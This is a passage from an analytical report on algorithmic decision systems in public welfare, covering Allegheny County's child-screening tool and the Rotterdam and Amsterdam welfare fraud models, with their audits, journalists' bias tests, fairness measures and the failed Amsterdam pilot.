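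This argument is strong because, according to the earlier *Frequently-Asked Questions*, only 1% of the investigated low-risk reports had led to a foster placement within two years, while half of the investigated high-risk ones had. Staff had no scores at the time, so the tool could not have influenced these results. Staff had investigated many families for little reason and had not investigated the cases of other children even though the records suggested serious danger.

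Other tools may also be worse. About two thirds of US states use a version of Structured Decision Making, a risk assessment that caseworkers fill in by hand. Researchers in California compared it with a predictive model and found that 74.9% of the children the model ranked in the top 7% later entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group picked by the manual tool. But evidence for using some predictive model doesn't justify every choice in Allegheny County's, such as the household label or the jail record. The comparison with unaided staff also doesn't cover a tool that displays the wrong scores.

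The county's evidence on race is better than its critics sometimes acknowledge. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) describes a second evaluation, in which the Stanford team compared discretionary reports, which staff can choose whether to investigate, with mandatory reports, which they must investigate by law. The tool could not affect the decision to investigate mandatory reports. The share of investigations that led to a case fell by 20% for discretionary reports and by 18.4% for mandatory ones, so the tool probably had little to do with the decline. But repeat reports fell in the discretionary group and rose in the mandatory group, which suggests that the tool and the policies around it helped.

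The Stanford team estimated that the gap between Black and white children had shrunk by 32% for investigations, 92% for opened cases and 100% for removals from home. Only the figure for opened cases was statistically significant. The 2024 paper repeats all three without marking which one was significant.

It also cites a 2023 study in which Katherine Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan found that the gap in investigations of the highest-risk reports had fallen from 10.6 to 1.8 points. In its summary of the second Stanford evaluation, the county called this study independent, although two of the three researchers had developed the tool. The year before, the county gave the Associated Press an unpublished analysis by the developers that found no significant effect on the gap in investigations.

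Research elsewhere is consistent with the county's claim. *Better Together* (2025) describes a field experiment in which access to a similar score reduced the racial gap in investigations of low-scoring children. So even when the scores are more unequal than the staff's decisions, as Cheng and colleagues found, showing them to staff can leave those decisions no more unequal, or even make them less so. Both findings depend on workers continuing to use their own judgement.

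The 2024 paper gives a less candid account of the fault than the county had given before. It places the fault in the tool's first year and mentions "some" incorrect scores, but the county had told the Associated Press that it lasted more than two years. The paper cites the episode mainly as proof that staff do not follow the score blindly.

Allegheny County was still using the tool in 2026, according to its Department of Human Services' public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The page describes the score as an estimate of how likely a child is to experience harm within two years, but the model predicts whether the child will be removed from home. A council member who relied on the page would have no reason to ask how often the two outcomes differ.

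## Rotterdam: the audit office, the journalists and the welfare fraud model

Allegheny County's official reviewers had the county's cooperation and still missed a fault in its software. In 2021, Rotterdam's audit office found serious problems with the city's welfare fraud model without running it. Journalists later obtained the model and measured how much more often it flagged some groups than others.

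### How the model chose people

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare benefits, and every year the city investigates some of them to check that they are still entitled to what they get. From 2017 to 2021 it chose many of these people with a model it had built with the consulting firm Accenture. The model gave every recipient a score between 0 and 1, and the city ranked them by score. In an average year officials investigated roughly the top 1,000, according to *Methodology*, a technical account of the model by the investigative journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports.

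Some investigations checked only bank statements or proof of address. In others, inspectors visited people at home and reportedly searched their laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to lower benefits, large repayments or the loss of benefits.

The model learned from the records of people the city had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". The "fraud" label included honest mistakes. The 315 inputs included age, sex, neighbourhood, marital status, language skills, how often a person had emailed the city and whether they played sports. Some inputs were caseworkers' opinions, including remarks on a person's appearance. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) points out that almost none of the inputs had a direct causal link to fraud. They included the number of days a person had been excused from applying for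 jobs because of a doctor's note or similar reason, but not the amount of benefit the person received.

The city used a method called gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, in this case 500. A decision tree is a short series of yes/no questions, such as whether the person is a woman, in which each answer determines the next question. The answers lead to a number for that person. The software builds each new tree to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones, then adds up the 500 numbers and rescales the total to get the score. No tree has more than nine questions, so anyone could follow one of them, but the whole model may have as many as 4,500. Unlike Allegheny County's model, it has no fixed weight for each input, so having a child might raise one person's score a lot and another's hardly at all, depending on their other answers.

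Early in the project, the team avoided the serious mistake of training its model on information that nobody has when choosing whom to investigate. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), a draft report by the city government's own team, explains that the first data mostly described people's circumstances after an investigation had ended. Without those facts, the remaining data were too limited for the model to beat random selection, so the team obtained a much larger set of 44 tables on about 80,000 people, though nobody had a good description of what the tables contained.

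### What the audit office found

In April 2021 the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), a report on the city's use of algorithms that took the fraud model as an example. It found that the city had no complete list of its algorithms, that nobody held final responsibility for them, and that the city did not evaluate whether they did better than older methods. For the fraud model, the auditors could not trace how staff had settled ethical questions, and welfare recipients could not see what part the model had played in their selection for an investigation.

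Most of these findings are about the organisation, not the model. They explain why nobody would have noticed if the model was bad but, like the Arkansas officials' admissions, they did not show that its results were wrong.

The auditors' most specific warning was about low literacy. The model had no input for ethnic origin, but it had many for language, and people who have migrated to the Netherlands are more likely to struggle with Dutch. Low literacy could therefore act as a proxy for ethnic origin and bias the results, and the auditors judged that the city had not done enough to prevent this. A careful reader can spot a possible proxy from the list of inputs alone. The list does not show how strongly the proxy affects the scores, or in which direction, so the auditors wrote only that there was a chance of bias.

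Four days after the audit appeared, FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a trade union and a civil rights group, dropped that caution and told the city council in a letter that people with low literacy automatically rose up the list of suspected fraudsters. No one had yet publicly tested this claim. The letter also relied on firmer evidence, the audit's finding that the city had no documentation of how the fraud model worked. It asked the council to halt risk profiling until the city could show that the profiling was lawful, and to offer people help with their paperwork, since most violations were mistakes and not deliberate fraud.

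Council members had faced a similar choice in July 2019, when most of them thought the city could keep using SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, in two neighbourhoods. The mayor ended its use there anyway because he doubted it was legal, and a court banned the system in February 2020.

### An internal audit that reassured

Before the audit office reported, the city had asked its internal auditors to examine the same model. They were much more positive than the audit office, according to a junior minister's answers to members of the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. They concluded that the developers had thought carefully about preventing bias. Their reasons were that the inputs contained no protected characteristics such as nationality, that the model's data had codes in place of names and other identifiers, and that staff screened the results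 to avoid unnecessary investigations.

None of these reasons shows that the model treated groups alike. Replacing names with codes does not stop a model from using language skills. Screening the results may spare some people an investigation, but it does not change the ranking. The statement about protected characteristics was also wrong, because the inputs included sex and marital status, which Dutch equal treatment law protects. Nationality was indeed missing, but proxy variables matter precisely when such a characteristic is left out. The internal auditors' reasons would have been the same whether the model flagged people with weak Dutch slightly more often or five times as often.

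The junior minister agreed that proxies could cause bias but declined to stop the project, because cities are themselves responsible for obeying the law. He added that he had no overview of how other cities used algorithms. The city admitted that after four years the project was no longer a pilot in practice, although its name still suggested it was.

### How the city responded

The mayor and aldermen accepted all six of the audit office's recommendations. In July 2021 the city received a plan for supervising its riskier algorithms. In *Governance voor de verantwoorde toepassing van hoog-risico-algoritmen in de gemeente Rotterdam*, Wierenga, Verbeek and Al-Saqaff (2021) of the consultancy Berenschot proposed three questions for the staff in charge of each system:

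- Is it impossible to explain the algorithm fully and briefly to an average resident?
- Does the city act on the result without a person assessing it first?
- Could the use of the algorithm conceivably lead to an unjust act against people or businesses?

A single "yes", or any doubt about an answer, marks the system as high-risk. The city must then describe its risks, list countermeasures and enter it in a public register. The first question alone would have marked the fraud model as high-risk, because nobody can briefly explain 500 decision trees in full. These questions suit people without technical training and direct attention to the systems that most need it. But the answers depend on a system's design and purpose, so they don't change if the system starts to make more mistakes.

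The city also removed some of the inputs. On 25 August 2021 Richard Moti, the alderman for work and income, published a letter that listed all 315 inputs and scored the importance of each, with age, the most important, at 100. Of the 14 inputs that van Schie and colleagues selected from the list, the city removed seven in 2021, including sex, physical and psychological problems, and several measures of Dutch proficiency. It kept the number of children, the length of a person's relationship, and a mother's age when she had her first child. Only mothers have a meaningful value for that last input, so it could still have stood in for sex.

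Moti's list is a good example of an explanation of the system. It let a council member see that the model used sex and language, which the internal auditors' summary had obscured. But an importance figure doesn't show the direction of a variable's effect. Sex scored 9.90, which shows that the model made some use of it but not whether being a woman raised or lowered a person's score.

The city suspended the model in 2021. It told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had found bias it could not eliminate, after changing the selection of inputs four times. It also concluded, after the criticism, that the language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for a migrant background. The audit therefore probably contributed to the decision, but the city's testing was the direct reason.

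The city probably suspended the model in mid-2021, the date Lighthouse Reports gives, but other accounts differ. Gemeente.nu, a Dutch news site for local government, reports that the city switched it off immediately after the audit. That is unlikely, because the answers to parliament in June 2021 treated it as still in use. Van Schie and colleagues write that the city stopped in 2023, after the journalists had exposed the bias, but their own table of Dutch systems lists the model as in use from 2018 to 2021. The journalists published their first articles on the model in December 2021 and their full tests of it in March 2023, both after the suspension.

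In March 2022 the interior minister answered questions prompted by the first articles. Her answers (Tweede Kamer, 2022) still described the model in the present tense and passed on the city's view that it was an efficient way to choose people for investigation. She did not mention that the city had put the model on hold, so members of parliament could easily have missed this.

### How the journalists got the model

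Lighthouse Reports sent more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries, according to its *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). It wanted the three things needed to examine how a model works: the code that builds it, the data it learned from, and the finished model file that turns a person's record into a score. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code.

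The city first gave the journalists the model's code, a list of its inputs and their importance, evaluations of its performance and a handbook for the city's data scientists. It handed over the model file in autumn 2022, after about a year of negotiation, when the journalists might have sued. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent a web page of charts showing the distribution of each input, such as how many people had lived at their address for a given time.

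In that page's source code, the journalists found the real records behind the charts, which the city had disclosed by accident. The records contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes. After taking legal advice, the journalists decided to keep them for the analysis and delete them after publication. The city confirmed the mistake and reported it to its privacy officer.

In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers noted that the public didn't get a full picture of the model until six years after its launch. He overstated the model's role when he described the city as using it to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people. The model chose about 1,000 people a year for investigation, and staff then decided what to do about their benefits.

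### The what-if tests

With the model file and the records, Lighthouse Reports could test who received high scores. It used the same cut-off as the city's code and counted the top 10% of scores as high-risk. Its simpler test was for statistical parity, which holds when two groups have the same chance of a flag:

P(flag | group A) = P(flag | group B)

The journalists scored the real records and compared groups such as men and women. If the model flagged everyone at the same rate, it would flag 10% of each group. It flagged about 17% of parents, almost 1.7 times that rate.

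That gap need not come from parenthood itself, since parents may also differ from other people in age, income or the length of their relationships. Controlled statistical parity deals with this by comparing people who are alike in everything else:

P(flag | group A, C = c) = P(flag | group B, C = c)

Here C stands for all the other characteristics. Few real people match on hundreds of inputs, so the journalists created matching pairs. They made two copies of the whole dataset, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. This amounts to a what-if test on more than 12,000 people at once, and they repeated it for every input.

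Some inputs had to change together. A record cannot belong to somebody who is not a parent but has two children, for example. The journalists found more than 130 such rules in the city's code and data. The comparison of real people and the what-if test often gave different results:

| Characteristic | Real people compared | Same people, characteristic changed |
|---|---|---|
| Being a parent | Over-represented by a factor of almost 1.7 | Over-represented by a factor of 1.09 with one child |
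| Not having met the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to get a flag | More than 1.5 times as likely, compared with having met it 720 days earlier |
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |

Most of the extra flags for parents therefore came from other characteristics that tend to go with parenthood. Being a woman raised the score directly, but other differences between men and women partly hid this effect. A council that saw only the comparison of real people would have overestimated the direct effect of parenthood and underestimated that of sex.

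About 20 of the inputs concerned language. The journalists made two copies of the data, giving everyone weak Dutch in one and strong Dutch in the other, and the model was 2.22 times as likely to flag people in the first. This is strong evidence for what the audit office had suspected.

One language input was a code for which of 265 languages a person spoke. Many people had the code 0, and they were over-represented among the high scores. The city admitted that it did not know what 0 meant. A council member can ask what a code means without knowing statistics, and the answer "we don't know" would have been a good reason to stop using the input.

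Poor Dutch is an imperfect proxy for ethnic origin. Turkish speakers were under-represented among the high scores, and the city pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also have low literacy. Still, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had found that using language to select people as high-risk is indirect discrimination by origin. Nationally, people of non-Western migrant background make up 51% of those on municipal benefits. Lighthouse Reports asked for Rotterdam's own figures, but the city refused.

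The journalists also combined several traits into profiles. Mothers with money problems were almost three times as likely to be flagged as men with the opposite traits, and migrant mothers were more than five times as likely as single Dutch men. These ratios describe extremes, because the journalists built the profiles from traits they already knew raised the score. But they also based the profiles on interviews with real people, including Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two who went through repeated investigations that found she had done nothing wrong.

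### Who was missing from the training data

Age was by far the most important input, and younger people got higher scores. When the journalists changed only age, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.559. The training set contained only 52 people under 27. A representative set of the same size would have contained about 880, since people under 27 make up 6.93% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients.

The model thus had very little evidence about the age group it treated as riskiest. Checking this takes no technical knowledge, only a count of the people that age in the training data and a count of those on benefits. The accidental disclosure may not have been necessary, because the city had meant to release a chart of the ages in the training data, and a chart with almost nobody under 27 would have prompted the same question. The Idaho judge who asked what had happened to most of the state's records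 was making a similar check.

The gap arose from how people had entered the data. The city had selected some at random, some after anonymous tips, and some in themed investigations that might cover, say, all young men on benefits in one neighbourhood. Suppose tips uncover more fraud than themed investigations, and more women than men are selected through tips. The model would then learn that women are riskier, even if women and men on benefits commit fraud equally often.

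About half of the people in the training data had the "fraud" label, compared with 21% of those the city had picked at random, so the model was not trained on a typical group of recipients.

### What the tests could not settle

The city did not give the journalists the outcomes of the investigations. They knew who the model would flag but not who had broken the rules, so they could not calculate hit rates or false alarm rates for men and women, or for people with strong and weak Dutch. Statistical parity does not adjust for base rates. If people with weak Dutch make more mistakes on their forms, even a perfectly accurate model would flag a larger share of them.

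The 2.22 therefore shows that language drove the flags, but not that the flags on people with weak Dutch were wrong more often. Even so, the city could not have defended the model on accuracy alone. In answers given in 2022, the interior minister explained that Dutch law allows unequal treatment only when it serves a legitimate aim, it is suitable for that aim and proportionate, and no less intrusive method exists. If language was causing the mistakes, help with the forms, as the union had suggested, would be a less intrusive method.

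Lighthouse Reports acknowledges other limits. The tests used the training data, where people scored higher than ordinary recipients, so the cut-off for a flag was higher than in real use. Changing one trait sometimes created unlikely people, such as somebody over 60 with a small child. The journalists repeated the tests on artificial records that resembled the real ones and mostly got similar results. They tested only the version of the model that the city used in 2020 and 2021. The city retrained the model every year, and about 70% of the inputs matched those of the first version.

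The city could have done much of this itself. Its code included a script that checked whether people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status were over-represented in the top 10% of scores. The data scientists' handbook did not mention the script, and the city confirmed that nobody had used it. No procedure required anyone to run it or report the results. The script would have exposed the pattern for age. It did not check language, so it might have missed the proxy that worried the audit office, although the district check could have hinted at it.

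### How many investigations found something

Rotterdam's random checks found some irregularity in about 21% of cases, and the city's own evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. As an illustration, if both figures applied to ordinary recipients, about 315 of every 1,000 people the model sent for investigation would have an irregularity and 685 would not.

The city's 2017 pilot offers a real comparison. Investigators looked into the benefits of 151 people with high scores and of a randomly chosen control group. They counted a hit when the city ended the benefit or reclaimed money. About 40% of the high scorers were hits, compared with 30% of the control group:

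| Per 1,000 investigations | Irregularities found by random choice | Irregularities found with the model | Fruitless investigations with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration: 21% at random, model 50% better | 210 | 315 | 685 |
| 2017 pilot, scaled up | 300 | 400 | 600 |

In both calculations, the model produces about 100 more finds per 1,000 investigations than random choice, but at least 600 people are investigated without a find. Describing the model as "50% better" sounds impressive and leaves out those fruitless investigations. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance curve for Lighthouse Reports, called the model "essentially random guessing". If the pilot was right, that understates its performance, because the curve covers the whole range of scores, and a model that is weak overall can still do somewhat better than chance among the highest scores.

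Both rows are imprecise. With 151 high scorers, the 40% could be off by about eight points either way. The city tested later versions on past investigations held back from training. If about half of those investigations had found fraud, as in the training data, a 50% gain on them would not imply a 50% gain among ordinary recipients.

In the pilot's best result, the city ended the benefits of 22% of high scorers, compared with 9% of the control group, a difference too large to explain by chance. The project team estimated the model could save about €2 million a year if the city used it for 3,000 investigations.

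The pilot also qualifies the audit office's finding that nobody evaluated whether algorithms beat older methods. Gemeente Rotterdam had at least compared the model with random choice. It also reported signs that the model did better than earlier methods, such as profiles based on people's housing, but the numbers were too small to confirm this. The city had retrained the model every year since the 2017 test, so the test was weak evidence about later versions.

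The city already had better evidence, because until 2021 it continued to investigate a random sample of recipients alongside those the model had chosen. It could have given the council the hit rates for both groups every year, at almost no extra cost. If the model had stopped working, the two rates would have converged. Broken down by language or sex, the same figures would have shown which groups bore most of the fruitless investigations, the one thing the journalists could not find out.

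### Whether recipients could have found the problem

The audit office had criticised the city for not informing recipients about the model. In the 2022 answers to parliament, the interior minister said that a city need not warn people before an investigation, but that once it hears them, it must tell them that an algorithm led to the investigation and explain how the algorithm works, so that they can respond and correct any mistakes.

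Such an explanation could help someone whose record contained an error, like a language course the city had failed to register. But as in the invented welfare office, it would have done little to expose bias, because a young woman flagged partly for her age and her level of Dutch would have had nothing to correct if both were recorded accurately. In Arkansas and Idaho, people knew how many hours or dollars they had lost, and lawyers could compare their cases. In Rotterdam, an invitation to an investigation looked much the same however the person had been chosen.

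### After the model

The audit office examined the subject again at the council's request and published *Kleur bekennen* ("showing your colours") on 13 May 2024 (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2025). According to Gemeente.nu, the report's criticism was much milder than in 2021 because the city now had a procedure for assessing algorithms and a public register. In mid-September 2024 the register listed 8 high-risk and 12 low-risk algorithms. The auditors had identified more than 60 that might be risky, some of them very advanced.

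They also found it unclear how officials arrived at their risk ratings, and the office's director, Marjolein van Asselt, called the internal supervision weak. The city had promised to involve residents in developing algorithms but had not started. Van Asselt's main objection was that officials were settling questions that belonged to politicians, such as how much unfairness to accept in return for better results. An auditor can point out that a model flags people with weak Dutch twice as often, but elected representatives should decide whether that is acceptable.

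The alderman responsible, Maarten Struijvenberg, agreed that the council should set the limits. In a letter of 2 October 2024, Gemeente Rotterdam listed decisions for the council, including which risks were unacceptable, how to weigh performance against risk, and when to allow algorithms that derive their own rules from data. Struijvenberg proposed that the council adopt an existing national code of 30 values for digital government and choose which to emphasize. The council approved a set of values in October 2025. Values such as transparency and non-discrimination are a reasonable start, but they do not set a limit on the number of fruitless investigations.

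*Rotterdams Algoritmekader 2025-2028*, which Versteeg (2025) wrote for the city administration on 15 October 2025, asked the council to adopt a new framework for algorithms. Under the framework, before the city uses an algorithm, staff must record in the register what performance it has to achieve and by when. They must also consider alternatives, including not using an algorithm, and check the safeguards periodically. If the register had contained a required hit rate for the fraud model, and staff had reported the actual rate each year, the council could have judged the model without understanding its decision trees.

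The framework exempts generic software such as Excel, but it does not repeat the 2021 plan's warning that an algorithm built inside such a program still counts. Idaho's care budgets, which were calculated by simple addition and subtraction, show how much harm a spreadsheet could do. The city had also not yet written its guidance on bias and on explaining algorithms to residents, more than four years after the audit office criticised it on both.

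It is unclear whether Rotterdam will replace the fraud model. In 2023 the city told Lighthouse Reports that it was redesigning the system for "maximum transparency, easy to explain and without any appearance of bias", but declined to share details. It also conceded that no such model could be entirely free of bias. The 2025 framework does not mention a new fraud model. Amsterdam, meanwhile, had set out to build its own, fairer model.

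## Amsterdam: a live trial of a fraud model against caseworkers

Rotterdam had a script for checking its fraud model for bias but never ran it. Amsterdam checked its own model, Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), for bias before it affected anyone, and checked its caseworkers for bias too. Smart Check still failed its trial on real applications in 2023, and the city dropped it.

Rotterdam's model ranked people already on benefits, while Smart Check dealt with new applications. In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes anything suspicious to the enforcement department. Investigators can then demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations.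 The figures came from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator.

The city planned for Smart Check to eventually replace the caseworker's first reading. It wanted to run fewer investigations and find problems in a larger share of them. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that applicants who receive too much benefit have to repay the excess, so catching errors early also protects them from debt.

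Design work began in 2019. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) dates the project from 2021, perhaps because the city first showed its plans to welfare recipients that autumn.

### One curve for each input

Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model designed for people to read. Like Rotterdam's model, it adds up many small decision trees, but each tree uses only one input. The software cycles through the inputs repeatedly, making a tiny correction for each. It can then combine all the trees for one input, such as the number of addresses, into a curve that shows how many points each value contributes.

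The finished model is a starting value plus one reading from each curve:

total = starting value + f₁(input 1) + f₂(input 2) + … + f₁₅(input 15)

A second formula, 1/(1 + e^(−total)), turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. Amsterdam's model sent applications scoring above 0.56 for further investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the journalists' technical account of their analysis.

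The 15 inputs included the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier claims for benefits. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. With invented numbers, one applicant's score might look like this:

| Part of the score | Applicant's value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −0.30 |
| Addresses on file | 3 | +0.30 |
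| Assets | €2,000 | +0.10 |
| Earlier benefits | Yes | −0.10 |
| The other 12 inputs | | +0.20 |
| Total | | +0.20 |

A total of 0.20 gives a score of 0.55, just below the threshold. If the address curve were at +0.45 for four addresses, one more address would raise the score to 0.59 and trigger a flag. Anyone with the curves could work this out on a calculator. Unlike the fixed weights in Allegheny County's model, a curve can bend. For example, a second address can add nothing while a fourth adds a lot. The method can also include terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as a grid.

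*The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) lists explainability among the city's measures against harm from its algorithms. Because the model was readable, staff could see which data had led to a flag, and the journalists, who obtained several versions of the model, could score an imaginary applicant. But, as with the address changes in the invented welfare office, a curve doesn't show which groups tend to have many addresses or how often flags on them are wrong.

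### Approvals and an objection

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also assessed its effects on privacy and human rights. The reviewers could judge the plans and how the city would handle personal data. No one yet had results from live use, so their approval was not evidence that the model would work on real applicants.

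The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, rejected the same plans. *Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), written for the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, describes the consultation. In late 2021 the development team gave the members a detailed presentation on the model's purpose, its data and inputs, the bias analysis and the effect on staff's work, then answered questions. Two more meetings followed.

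In March 2022 the members advised the city to stop. They objected that the model treated year of birth as a risk factor, which they considered discriminatory, and that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without democratic control. They also called the project "disproportionate" because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the city would process the personal data of 1,000 applicants to look for about 30.

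Their 3% fits the city's own figures. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of people, and fewer than half of the investigations found anything, which comes to about 3% of applications.

The city dropped year of birth and reduced the number of inputs, but went ahead. To object to year of birth, the members needed only a list of inputs, which could also have been made for an unreadable model. Their main objection did not depend on how the model worked.

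Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the project, because its members feared another scandal. He may be right. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which even a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in such systems only slightly. The council would probably have rejected a model that worked well, so its advice was not evidence that the model malfunctioned. But the approvals did not settle, for the people concerned, whether the city may score everyone in order to find 3%.

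### Testing the model and the caseworkers

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the case had deserved investigation, which more than half had. The investigations covered people whom staff already found suspicious, so they differed from ordinary applicants. The city also admitted that the labels left room for personal judgement. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, warned that the model could learn the caseworkers' biases from such records.

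Testing for bias required the city to decide what counted as bias. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version of the model show how much depends on that choice:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not deserve investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
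| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks worse for non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures, but its flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would burden each group equally. It decided against equalising the share of flags that were wrong because it considered that measure too narrowly focused on efficiency.

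Equalising the share of each group that is wrongly flagged can widen the gap in how often flags are wrong. The share of a group that is wrongly flagged equals the share flagged times the share of those flags that are wrong. This is 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants (53.0% × 33.3%) and 13.7% for Dutch applicants (34.6% × 39.6%). To bring 17.7% down to 13.7%, the city has to flag fewer non-Dutch applicants. If it drops the weakest cases first, the remaining flags on non-Dutch applicants are right more often, which widens the gap because flags on Dutch applicants were already wrong more often. Lighthouse Reports found that this gap did grow after the city's correction.

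The city's measure also understated the burden on blameless non-Dutch applicants. Those who did not deserve investigation were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as their Dutch counterparts, but the city's measure put the ratio at 1.3. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data deserved investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch, so the wrongful flags fell on a proportionally smaller group of blameless non-Dutch applicants. The two ratios would be nearly the same among ordinary applicants, because almost all ordinary applicants are blameless.

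To test the model in conditions closer to real use, the city ran it on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men.

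The city also measured its caseworkers in the same way, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, the first model was more biased than the caseworkers.

The developers then corrected the model by reweighting, which makes some training records count for more than others. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the records deserved investigation, and 40 of 100 Western ones. If each of those 60 non-Western records counts as 0.83 of a record and each of the other 40 counts as 1.25, both sets total about 50. Swapping the weights does the same for the Western records. Both groups then appear equally likely to deserve investigation, so inputs that merely help to tell them apart are less useful to the model. The city needed people's nationality to set the weights, though nationality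 was never an input to the model.

After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. The developers did not try to correct any other bias. Internal tests also showed that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

### The pilot

The city planned to start the pilot in March 2023 but told the elected city council about it only that month. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party councillor, said the council was "being informed" and not asked to vote. By then the project had been running for more than three years, and the development team had passed its own bias test.

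The pilot most likely ran from April to August 2023, the dates given by Openresearch.amsterdam. *Researchworthiness*, the project's entry in the national Algorithm Register, gives April to July, but the city apparently wrote it while the pilot was under way, so July may have been the planned end. Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. The register's end date of September 2023 is presumably when the city stopped using the algorithm.

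The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. The city had decided in advance to test whether the model could treat applicants without bias and whether it could detect problem applications better and more fairly than caseworkers.

It is unclear how directly the trial compared the model with staff. According to Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The procedure described in the register may explain the disagreement. An enforcement worker checked whether each flagged application deserved investigation. Income support staff handled the rest and could still refer one to enforcement. People therefore looked at every application, but the worker checking a flagged one knew that the model had flagged it.

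That procedure is enough to count false alarms, but not to learn what caseworkers would have done with the same applications. Learning that would have required caseworkers to screen the applications without seeing the model's label, and investigators to examine every application that either the model or a caseworker flagged. The finding that the model was no better than caseworkers probably comes from a comparison with the caseworkers' earlier results.

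On that comparison, the model failed its main purpose. The city had wanted fewer investigations and got more, and investigators were barely more likely to find something than under the old process. The bias had also changed direction since the first test:

| | Sex | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women wrongly flagged more often | Dutch nationals wrongly flagged more often |
| First model, in testing | Men wrongly flagged 14% more often | Non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged 30% more often |
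| Reweighted model, in testing | The gap remained | Almost equal |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Women wrongly flagged 22% more often | Dutch nationals wrongly flagged more often |

Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive, but it includes no performance figures. The journalists used counts the city supplied, so their finding on performance carries more weight.

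The two accounts of bias may both be right, because the results could show a clear gap in one direction and still leave the city unable to say whether the model discriminated. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. If its rate for women was 22% higher, it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. Even if the model treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same ratio would be much harder to attribute to chance.

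### Why the readable model and the bias test gave no warning

The pilot used the same reweighted model that had looked fair in testing, so the curves that staff could read were the same when it looked biased in live use, and only the applicants had changed. Someone who studied all 15 curves in May 2023 would have seen nothing wrong, because the problem was in how the model's scores matched up with real people.

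The model probably flagged too many applications because its threshold was too low. A score of 0.56 meant that an application looked slightly more like past cases that deserved investigation than those that did not, in records with about equal numbers of each. Cases that deserve investigation are rarer among live applications. If they make up only 7%, and both groups otherwise look as they did in the records, the chance that an application scoring 0.56 deserves investigation falls from about 56% to about 9%. Lighthouse Reports thinks that raising the threshold would easily have solved this problem.

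The 3% figure that the Participation Council had cited was a sign of the same weakness. Council members used it to argue about proportionality, but it could also have prompted a technical question that anyone can ask: how common were problem cases in the data that the developers used to build the model?

Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected. The developers chose the weights to offset a gap in the records of people staff had already suspected, and that gap may have been smaller or reversed among ordinary applicants. The developers had also adjusted the model until it passed the test, so the test was a less independent check than it had been the first time.

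In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the fairness researcher Hilde Weerts says that one can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. Amsterdam's experience partly supports this. The early test found a serious bias before the model harmed anyone, but it could not guarantee that the corrected model would stay fair with new applicants. The change appeared only in the counts from the pilot.

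### Testing on data the city could not share

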